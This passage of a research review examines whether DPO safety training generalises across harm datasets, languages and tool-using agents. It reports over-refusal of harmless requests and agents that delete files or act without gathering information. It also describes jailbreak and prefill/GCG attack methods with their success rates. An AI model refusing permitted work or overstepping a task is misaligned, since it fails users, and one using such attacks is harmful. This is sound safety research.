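# Whether Safety Gains from Preference Training Carry Over to Other Harm Datasets, Model Sizes and Training Objectives

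## How preference training makes a model safer, and four ways to test whether the gain carries over

In preference training, a developer collects two responses to each prompt, marks the better one, and adjusts a language model's parameters to make that response more likely relative to the other. When the goal is safety, most of the prompts are harmful, such as a request for help with a burglary, and the better response is the one that refuses or otherwise does no harm. A model usually refuses far more harmful requests after this training.

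It is less clear how far that improvement carries over. When a team trains one model on one dataset with one loss function and then counts fewer harmful answers, the result is evidence about that combination. The improvement may not hold with another collection of harmful requests, a larger model, a newer loss, or responses that the model writes itself during training. Most of the direct evidence comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, so conclusions about larger commercial systems are extrapolations.

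### From harmful prompts to preference pairs

An experiment on preference training for safety has five parts: a starting model, a set of harmful prompts, preference pairs built on those prompts, a loss that turns the pairs into parameter updates, and an evaluation in which a safety judge labels the trained model's answers.

The starting model can normally follow instructions because developers have already fine-tuned it on example answers. For research, it helps if the model has had no safety training, since any later refusals must then come from the new pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) started from "abliterated" versions, which lack the built-in safeguards, of three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. These versions answered 73% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark.

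Three public datasets supply the pairs in much of this research. The oldest is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how its harmlessness part was collected. Crowdworkers wrote their own prompts to provoke a model into harmful replies. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, so the other counts as preferred. This part holds 42,000 comparisons, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so the dialogues drift towards bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore that behaviour thoroughly, but warned that such data are probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

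*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its opening questions mainly from a separate set of attack dialogues that Anthropic had released, and used a small model, Alpaca-7B, to write several answers to each. Annotators called an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. They then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which answer was less harmful. Preference training uses the comparisons, which are noisier than the safety labels.

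PKU-SafeRLHF comes from an overlapping group at Peking University. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, report that language models wrote most of the prompts, with one 70-billion-parameter model producing 64% and an uncensored model another 14%. Three small Alpaca models wrote the answers, which people and an AI system jointly labelled using 19 harm categories and three severity levels. This dataset also has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness preference identifies the safer of two answers, though both may be unsafe.

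Research teams have converted labels of this kind into training pairs in different ways. SafeDPO, as described in *BSO* (2026), swaps the preference in any pair where the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) preferred the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer response otherwise. Kumar and colleagues merged PKU-SafeRLHF with HH-RLHF and kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840. Two models described as trained "on PKU-SafeRLHF" may therefore have been trained on rather different pairs.

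### The DPO loss

The most common loss in this literature is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older and more laborious procedure. In that procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to earn high reward without moving too far from where it started:

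$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing unusual text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

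DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model. The best policy under the objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it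 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The quantity in square brackets is the log-ratio gap: how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Each log-ratio times $\beta$ is that response's implicit reward, the reward for which the current policy would be the best one.

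For example, a prompt might ask how to break into a neighbour's house, with a refusal as the chosen response and instructions as the rejected one. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the refusal's log-ratio to +2 and lowers the instructions' log-ratio to −3, the refusal becomes about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the instructions about a twentieth as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is then 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting and the one Kumar and colleagues used, the loss falls to $-\ln\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47.

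That is still a large loss for a pair on which the policy has moved a good deal. The reason is the small $\beta$: a gap of 5 corresponds to a predicted probability of only 62% that an annotator would prefer the refusal. The pair therefore keeps pulling on the parameters, with a weight of 0.38 against 0.5 at the start, and a gap of 50 would bring the loss down to about 0.007. It never reaches zero, so a wider gap always scores better. (A rival loss, IPO, sets a fixed target for the gap instead.)

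The loss also depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same 0.47, even though both responses have become much rarer and the probability has moved to responses outside the pair. Xu and colleagues built a toy case with three possible responses, in which the data compare only the first two and the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. A policy can minimise the DPO loss here by producing the chosen response 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and the rejected one never. The original objective would rule out this policy, because its KL penalty covers every response the policy can produce, not just the two in the data. So the reference model restrains a DPO-trained policy less than the derivation suggests, at least where the pairs are sparse.

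### Counting harmful answers

A falling loss shows that the policy fits the preference pairs. Researchers test whether it has become safer by giving it harmful prompts, letting it generate its own responses, and counting how many are harmful.

AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are test sets that come up repeatedly. AdvBench's 500 harmful instructions come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and an answer counts as harmful if it attempts to comply. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. A classifier decides whether an answer exhibits the behaviour. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gathered unsafe instructions from ten earlier datasets and added their own until they had ten for each of 44 topics. Each answer is labelled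 as fulfilment or refusal, and one that opens with an apology but then gives substantial help counts as fulfilment.

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other three tests. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions.

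Two measures summarise the counts. The harmful response rate is the share of plainly worded harmful requests that a model answers harmfully; some papers report its complement, the safety rate. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer when someone has disguised the request or otherwise tampered with the input. Papers vary in how they use these terms, so readers need to check the prompts before comparing figures. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), for instance, also applies "attack success rate" to plain requests from AdvBench and SORRY-Bench.

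The plain DPO runs by Kumar and colleagues show that the distinction matters. The researchers report results before training and the average of three DPO training runs. In the prefill attack, the attacker forces the answer to begin with the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of a harmful response. GCG adds a computer-optimised string of tokens to the request to break down refusals.

| Model | SORRY-Bench, plain | AdvBench, plain | Prefill attack | GCG attack |
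|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% → 28.9% | 93.8% → 15.6% | 88.2% → 41.6% | 67.6% → 23.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.3% → 35.2% | 94.4% → 45.9% | 88.8% → 60.0% | 68.8% → 31.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 74.2% → 17.8% | 73.1% → 2.1% | 82.0% → 34.2% | 67.1% → 16.4% |

Training cut every figure, and over-refusal on XSTest was at most 1.6%. But the prefill attack succeeded at least a third of the time on all three models, including Yi-1.5-9B, which had almost stopped answering AdvBench prompts. The columns use different prompts, so the attacks don't account for all of the difference between them. Even before training, the GCG figures are lower than the plain ones, which would be strange if only the attack had changed.

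All these numbers depend on the judge. Kumar and colleagues used a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, and checked it against human labels on 200 answers. It agreed on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it marked as safe an answer that people considered unsafe, so their reported rates of unsafe answers are probably slightly too low. An open judge, Llama-Guard-2-8B, agreed with the same labels on 84.5%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates before its answer is judged can also shift the attack success rate, by up to 30% under the word-matching metrics of earlier work. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence, and comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are more reliable.

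### The trained model and the recipe

A safety gain can carry over to new prompts or to new training runs, and each needs a different experiment. To test the first, researchers leave the trained model unchanged and give it prompts from a new source. A good result is encouraging for whoever deploys that model. To test the second, they change one part of the training method, train again from the beginning, and check whether harmful answers fall by a similar amount. Success here matters to developers who want to use the method themselves.

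For a finished model the usual summary is the generalisation gap, performance on in-distribution prompts minus performance on out-of-distribution ones:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{gen}} = \text{performance}_{\text{in-distribution}} - \text{performance}_{\text{out-of-distribution}}$$

In-distribution prompts come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A model that answers safely 90% of the time on these prompts and 75% of the time on prompts from other sources has a gap of 15 points. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) computed such gaps in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, using PKU-SafeRLHF as the in-distribution set and BeaverTails and DataAdvisor as the outside sets. They measured performance as the share of answers that a judge model rated at least as good as a reference answer.

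A model that is safe 40% of the time everywhere has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a model is safe. A large gap may only mean that the outside prompts are harder. Comparing each score with the starting model's score on the same prompts helps with both problems. Both scores must also use the same measure, which papers do not always provide. Kumar and colleagues report in-distribution performance as the share of held-out pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability, which is 84% to 89% for plain DPO. They report out-of-distribution performance as a harmful response rate, so subtracting one from the other doesn't produce a meaningful gap.

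To check how different the "outside" prompts are, Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell their training prompts from those of each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored between 0.96 and 1.00 for all three benchmarks, and 0.50 when both sets came from the training data. So the benchmarks differ from the training set, although some of the difference may be style. AdvBench was the easiest to separate, and Xie and colleagues point out that all its prompts are imperatives.

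Some benchmarks also share material. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 58% of those published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones. HarmBench modelled its standard behaviours partly on AdvBench, and SORRY-Bench drew on both. Good results on all three are therefore weaker evidence of breadth than good results on three independent benchmarks. The review also found that 78% of the datasets are in English only, so the usual tests don't cover most languages.

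Most published checks vary one or more of four things: the harm data, the model, the loss, and the source of the responses. To vary the harm data, researchers can test a finished model on other harmful prompts or train a new model on other pairs, as Kumar and colleagues did when they repeated their comparison on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails. The other three changes always require another training run, whether researchers use a larger or different model, a loss such as IPO, or online DPO, where the policy writes fresh responses during training. These runs first test the training recipe, and researchers can test how the new model handles unfamiliar prompts only afterward.

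Such a rerun can give a very different result from the original. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), Llama-3 8B reached a safety rate of 78.3% after DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, while Mistral 7B reached 45.2% with the same training method, dataset and judge.

Choices other than the loss can matter just as much, including some that a paper may mention only in passing. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on safety pairs with DPO and raised its safety rate from 41.6% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset, used the result as the reference model for a fresh DPO run, and reached 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses, and then pairs with two safe ones, brought the rate to 95.8%, although the second removal made the answers much less helpful. All of these gains came with the same DPO loss, so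 a team that switched to a new loss and cleaned its pairs at the same time could easily credit the loss with an improvement that came from the cleaning.

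## Transfer to other harm datasets

Ordinary DPO usually makes a model safer on harmful requests that were not in its training data, including requests on new topics or disguised in new ways. Repeating the training on another public dataset improves safety less reliably, because preference labels mean different things across datasets and some datasets contain few pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one. Most of the evidence comes from English prompts and chat-only models. The evidence for other languages and for agents that use tools is scarcer and more mixed.

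### New topics and new disguises

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, such as by putting it in a story, a role-play or an odd format, so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO protects a model against topics and jailbreaks missing from its training data. They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and labelled them by hand with 27 topics. They then applied 18 existing jailbreaks to the requests and had a language model rewrite them in two other styles, as questions about the past and as requests for a technical report. The resulting dataset, Egida, contains 61,830 prompts.

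Egida's training and test prompts share no topics or attack styles. The training prompts cover violent crime, cybercrime, sexual content, hate, misinformation and self-harm. The test prompts cover illegal weapons and drugs, health, and non-violent crimes such as fraud, and they use the two attack styles that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models.

To build preference pairs, the researchers gave the training prompts to each model they planned to train and kept its unsafe answers as the rejected responses. Two other models wrote the chosen responses, working from undisguised versions of the requests and instructed to reply as safely as possible. Each pair therefore trains the model to treat a disguised request the way a cautious model treats a plain one. The process produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model.

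The researchers trained four models that had already had safety training from their developers: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. After DPO, the attack success rate on unseen topics and jailbreaks fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the models, most of the drop came within the first 2,000 pairs, while the smallest Qwen improved roughly in line with the amount of data. The large Llama also began to refuse many harmless requests. The largest training runs would cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

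Some of the unseen material closely resembles the training data. "Bioterrorism" is a training topic and "bioweapons" a test topic. One family of jailbreaks, ReNeLLM, has two variants in training and a third in the test. All the requests also come from the same nine sources, so their wording is probably similar. The seven variants of another jailbreak family, FuzzLLM, appear only in the test, so they are a better check of transfer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tested on two outside datasets, ALERT and DELPHI, and again found that more training data made models safer. There was little room for improvement on DELPHI and on ALERT's adversarial part, where every original model already had an attack success rate below 10%.

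The safety judge in this study, Llama-Guard-3-8B, agreed with individual human raters 78% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another (75%). The same judge had also screened the chosen responses, so the training data and the test use the same standard for a safe answer. A drop of 10 to 30 points is still too large to attribute to noisy labels alone.

### The amount of data and its variety

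Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested whether a model generalises better after training on more varied data. They trained on one, two, four or six topics and on between one and twelve attack styles, with varying numbers of pairs. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some settings, but not significantly. The number of pairs had a stronger effect. The researchers note that this contradicts earlier work by the team behind HarmBench.

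One possible reason is that refusals are similar across topics. A refusal to explain arson and a refusal to explain fraud often begin with the same words, so a model may learn most of what it needs for fraud from pairs about arson. The models' earlier training probably matters too. All four had already learned to refuse requests on many topics, and the new pairs may mainly have taught them to keep refusing when a request is disguised. A model with no safety training might need pairs on more topics.

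The extra pairs also have to be about safety. When the researchers replaced some of the Egida pairs with general preference data, attack success rose at every proportion they tried, and they advise against mixing the two.

Attack success also varied a great deal by attack style but little by topic. The most effective style differed between models, even within a family, so a developer can't assume that the jailbreak that works best on one model will work best on another.

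### A second dataset and held-out groups

Janiak and colleagues ran a stricter test than Egida's split by using prompts from other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. They started from LLaMA-7B, an early open model that they had fine-tuned on general instructions but not on safety. They then ran DPO on a mixture of instruction data and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that had one safe and one unsafe response. They used a judge model to detect false acceptances, which are answers to harmful questions that contain inappropriate or hazardous information.

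DPO cut the false acceptance rate from 17.4% to 1.9% on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, from 57.9% to 12.6% on BeaverTails, and from 91.4% to 2.6% on DataAdvisor. Raising the randomness of the model's answers hardly changed these results.

The model was already much weaker on the outside prompts before DPO, and the training removed most of that weakness. The generalisation gap on a combined safety score fell from 27 points to 8 for BeaverTails and from 49 to 0 for DataAdvisor.

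BeaverTails was the harder of the two outside datasets for the trained model, even though it is more similar to the training data. Kumar and colleagues found that its prompts overlap substantially with those of PKU-SafeRLHF. In this case at least, a test set's similarity to the training set was a poor guide to how well safety would carry over.

A narrower kind of test leaves one group of people or one attack strategy out of training. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiJaBench, a benchmark of 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts that try to make a model produce hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. A language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement, a setting such as history or science fiction, and one of four jailbreak strategies. Each group has about 2,000 prompts in each language that covers it, and all were built the same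 way, so the groups can be compared fairly. Across 14 models, the share of attacks that a model withstood differed by up to 42% depending on the group. Models resisted attacks on Black people comparatively well and attacks on people with disabilities badly.

Although that pattern suggests that models learn protection group by group, training on some groups also made a model safer on prompts about another in a test by Brito and colleagues. They trained a Llama model of about one billion parameters, using its own harmful answers as rejected responses and refusals from Google's Gemini as chosen ones. They removed every prompt about Native Americans from the training data. On those prompts, the share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 32% to 73%.

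In a second experiment, they trained the model with DPO on every jailbreak strategy except one that presents the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. The model withstood 6% of these attacks before training and 39% after. DPO helped here too, but most of the attacks still succeeded.

The first result is good evidence that a model doesn't need examples about every group. But it is a fairly easy test, since the training data contained the same settings and strategies and only the target was new. The new strategy was a bigger change, and the protection was correspondingly weaker. Neither experiment included harmless prompts, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing anything that resembles a MiJaBench prompt. They held out only one group and one strategy, so the results could differ for others.

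### What the labels in two standard datasets mean

All of these experiments used pairs in which a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one. Public preference datasets contain few such pairs. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. It labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

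They also report how many rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were safe (2.1%), how many chosen responses in HH-RLHF were unsafe (6.6%), and how many pairs had the right combination. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Type of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

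The common problem with the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF is that neither response in a pair is safe. Only about 0.3% of pairs are inverted, with the less safe response marked as the safer one, although Kumar and colleagues call the labels "effectively inverted". In their example, a user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to take petrol without paying. The chosen response gives advice on hiding the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help.

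Such a pair is correct by the dataset's rules, because annotators marked the less harmful of two answers. But training on it with DPO widens the log-ratio gap between two harmful answers, and nothing in the pair makes a refusal more likely. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that the model became safer when they removed pairs with two unsafe responses from their training data.

The HH-RLHF figures have a different explanation. The single-turn pairs outnumber the roughly 42,000 comparisons in the dataset's harmlessness part, so many must come from the helpfulness part. Annotators there were choosing the more useful answer, so pairs with two safe responses are to be expected. Such pairs can teach helpfulness but are nearly useless for teaching safety. Some work against safety, because annotators could reject a refusal for being unhelpful. In one example, a user asks for Senator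 Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the rejected response is the one that declines to give it.

After filtering, Kumar and colleagues had 6,962 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 from HH-RLHF, which they released together as PiKacHHU. Other teams could filter PKU-SafeRLHF similarly without a new judge, because it comes with safety labels on 265,000 question–answer pairs, according to Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025). Janiak and colleagues used such labels to select their pairs.

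One weakness of the audit is that GPT-4o-mini sorted the training pairs and later scored the trained models, so any blind spot it has affects both. Kumar and colleagues also report no DPO run on the unfiltered pairs, so their results don't show how much the filtering helped.

### The same loss on a different training set

Kumar and colleagues also applied their recipe to new pairs from BeaverTails. They left out all prompts that matched their first dataset and, for each remaining prompt, paired every safe response with every unsafe one, up to 50 pairs. They then trained two of the same starting models with plain DPO.

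The table gives the mean harmful response rate on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests whose categories follow the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO on the cleaned set | After DPO on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 58.5% |

DPO made both models safer with both datasets, but the size of the improvement depended on the dataset. It cut Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers by 70 points with the cleaned set and by only 20 with BeaverTails. For Qwen3-8B, the drops were 51 and 30 points. Llama-3-8B was the safer model after training on the cleaned set, but Qwen3-8B was safer after BeaverTails, so testing only one dataset would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model responds better to DPO.

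Other things changed along with the harm data. The BeaverTails training set had about 36,300 pairs, against 7,400 in the cleaned set. The full BeaverTails set, including pairs held out for testing, came from 4,617 prompts, so each prompt appeared nearly ten times on average, with different combinations of answers. Its safety labels came from human annotators instead of GPT-4o-mini. The figures for the cleaned set are averages of three training runs, while those for BeaverTails come from one run each. Results for Qwen3-8B can vary a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points on AdvBench across the three cleaned-set runs. Llama-3-8B's results varied by only 1 to 2.4 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 50.

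Kumar and colleagues favour label noise as the explanation. Models trained on the cleaned set gave the chosen response the higher probability in 86% to 89% of held-out pairs. For models trained on BeaverTails, the figure was only 61% to 63%, not far above chance. If annotators often disagreed about which responses were safe, the pairs would give the model conflicting training signals. But the held-out comparison uses raw log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer texts, so a difference in length between safe and unsafe answers could also account for some of the gap.

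Too little data probably didn't cause the weaker result, which came from the set with five times as many pairs. Halving the BeaverTails pairs also made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B under the staged curriculum that Kumar and colleagues compared with plain DPO. This doesn't contradict the Egida finding that volume matters, because the researchers there added pairs of the same kind and quality. A large set with unreliable or repetitive pairs can be less useful than a small, clean one.

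The experiment shows that DPO's benefit depends heavily on which pairs a team uses, but it does not show which property of the pairs is responsible. Identifying that property would require a fairer comparison, with equal numbers of prompts and pairs from each source, one judge for all the labels, and several runs.

### Weak harm categories behind a good average

A single harmful response rate can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. Kumar and colleagues sorted their training and test prompts into categories and counted harmful answers in each, pooling the three models that they had trained with plain DPO on the cleaned set. Some of the results were:

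| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful response rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

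Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts had a combined harmful response rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the other categories. These less common categories made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts, so the average harmful response rate depends on the benchmark's mix of categories as well as on the model.

Training coverage can't fully explain the differences between categories. Illegal activity made up more than a quarter of the training prompts, yet the models did three times as badly on it as on hate and violence. They never answered harmfully on child sexual abuse, which had almost no training prompts. Kumar and colleagues don't report results by category from before training, so we can't tell which categories DPO improved most.

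The cleaning may have reduced the number of pairs in some categories. GPT-4o-mini judged the pairs by a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. A response that helps with a deceptive political campaign might pass as safe under that policy, and the filter would then have dropped the pair for lacking an unsafe response.

These results also seem to conflict with Egida, where attack success varied little between topics. The starting models may explain the difference. The Egida models already had broad safety training, whereas the models here had lost theirs and had to learn refusal from about 7,400 pairs. Gaps in the training data would be more visible in these models.

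In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to most methods treating safety as a single quantity and applying the same pressure to every pair. A model can then look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their variant of DPO gives each category its own safety margin, which tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once the model has caught up. On two models, this raised overall harmlessness and helpfulness compared with six other preference-learning methods and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories.

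Safety training can even make a model easier to exploit in some harm categories. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how efficiently an attacker could turn computing power into harmful answers from Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning for safety. The safety-trained version was clearly harder to exploit than the original on harassment and misinformation, but easier on cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and illegal activities. This doesn't show that DPO, a different method, has the same effect, but it is a reason to publish results by category whatever the training method.

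### Other languages

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *MPO* that preference training for safety has mostly used one language at a time and struggles with noisy multilingual data.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained models with DPO as a baseline for a method of their own. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the test covered these and six more languages. The test requests also came from other datasets, so the trained models faced new material and, in most cases, a new language. The attack success rates on one of the two test sets, MultiJail, were:

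| Language | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic (in training) | 11.4% → 9.2% | 12.7% → 8.9% |
| Bengali (in training) | 14.0% → 1.6% | 22.2% → 15.6% |
| Italian | 22.5% → 2.9% | 14.0% → 8.9% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% → 4.8% | 10.5% → 9.8% |
| Korean | 17.5% → 1.9% | 13.3% → 10.5% |
| Thai | 10.8% → 1.9% | 9.5% → 8.9% |
| Javanese | 39.4% → 6.7% | 19.7% → 23.2% |
| Swahili | 69.5% → 53.3% | 94.9% → 94.9% |

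For Llama-3-8B, the gain carried over almost fully to five of the six new languages, and some of them improved more than Arabic, which was in the training data. Swahili remained weak, and on the second test set, translated from PKU-SafeRLHF, its rate rose slightly from 65.2% to 68.2%. For Qwen3-8B, DPO had much less effect in every language, and Javanese got a little worse.

The Swahili attack success rates are hard to interpret because Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as successful attacks, and Qwen3-8B writes Swahili badly. Training with the researchers' own method lowered its rate to 63.8%, but most of the answers still counted as successful attacks were invalid text, and only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe. Its 94.9% rate under DPO therefore probably reflects poor Swahili more than willingness to help with harm. They report that invalid answers were negligible for the other models,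 so the 53.3% for Llama-3-8B looks like a real safety failure. Llama-3-8B's safety gains also came with a drop in accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, from 48.2% to 41.5%.

DPO had less encouraging results in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), although the study used it only as a second step. The researchers first fine-tuned models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, with harmful prompts that they had translated from BeaverTails. They then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs on harmful prompts and 10,000 on harmless ones. They tested the models on AraSafe, a set of 12,077 Arabic prompts written by people.

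DPO raised refusal rates in one model and lowered them in three. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful prompts and from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful prompts and from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless ones. Two other models also refused less of both. Whether these shifts are improvements depends on how much over-refusal a developer will accept. The harmful response rate is also not simply 100% minus the refusal rate. Zbib and colleagues examined 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals and judged 25 to be harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused answers or safe changes of subject.

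Refusal rates also vary with how a language is written. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and numerals. After the first fine-tuning step, all five models that Zbib and colleagues tested refused about 90% or more of the harmful prompts in AraSafe, which is mostly in standard Arabic. On harmful prompts in Arabizi, all five refused less than 90%, and three refused less than 55%. The study did not repeat this test after DPO, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training.

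DPO may also fail in the language it targets. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, none of which made it more or less likely to answer harmful requests. Each test had only four to six questions, so this is weak evidence, but small projects in less common languages are likely to work under similar conditions.

### Agents that use tools

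An agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies such cases with ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools. In one task, a user wants to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent might delete important files. In another, a user says that a patient needs a larger dose of a medicine but doesn't give the amount. A safe agent would look it up in the medical documents. The agent shouldn't refuse either request, so preference pairs that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a burglar's, are of little obvious use here.

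All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. At least four had already received safety training from their developers, which suggests that such training doesn't carry over to these tasks. The evidence is indirect, because Plaut did not compare how a model without safeguards behaved as an agent before and after training on refusal pairs.

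DPO did work when the preference pairs came from records of agents' actions. Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two evaluator models score the resulting 3,888 records for safety on a scale from 0 to 3. Each pair was two records of the same task with scores at least two points apart. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Plaut never scored a trained model with the evaluator whose scores had shaped its training data, so the models couldn't succeed just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

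Safety improved sharply on the held-out tasks, and 84% of the gain remained after a second round of DPO that rewarded only helpfulness. However, the held-out tasks came from the same benchmark and tool simulator as the training tasks, so it is uncertain whether the improvement would carry over to real tools or to another set of tasks.

The safer agents were also less helpful. Across all the training configurations, safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions along nearly a straight line ($R^2 = 0.77$), and training on both goals at once only produced another point on that line. The training pairs included records that scored well on both, often because the agent had gathered information and then offered the user clear options without acting, but the models didn't learn this behaviour.

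## Why a model can fit its preference data and still answer harmful requests

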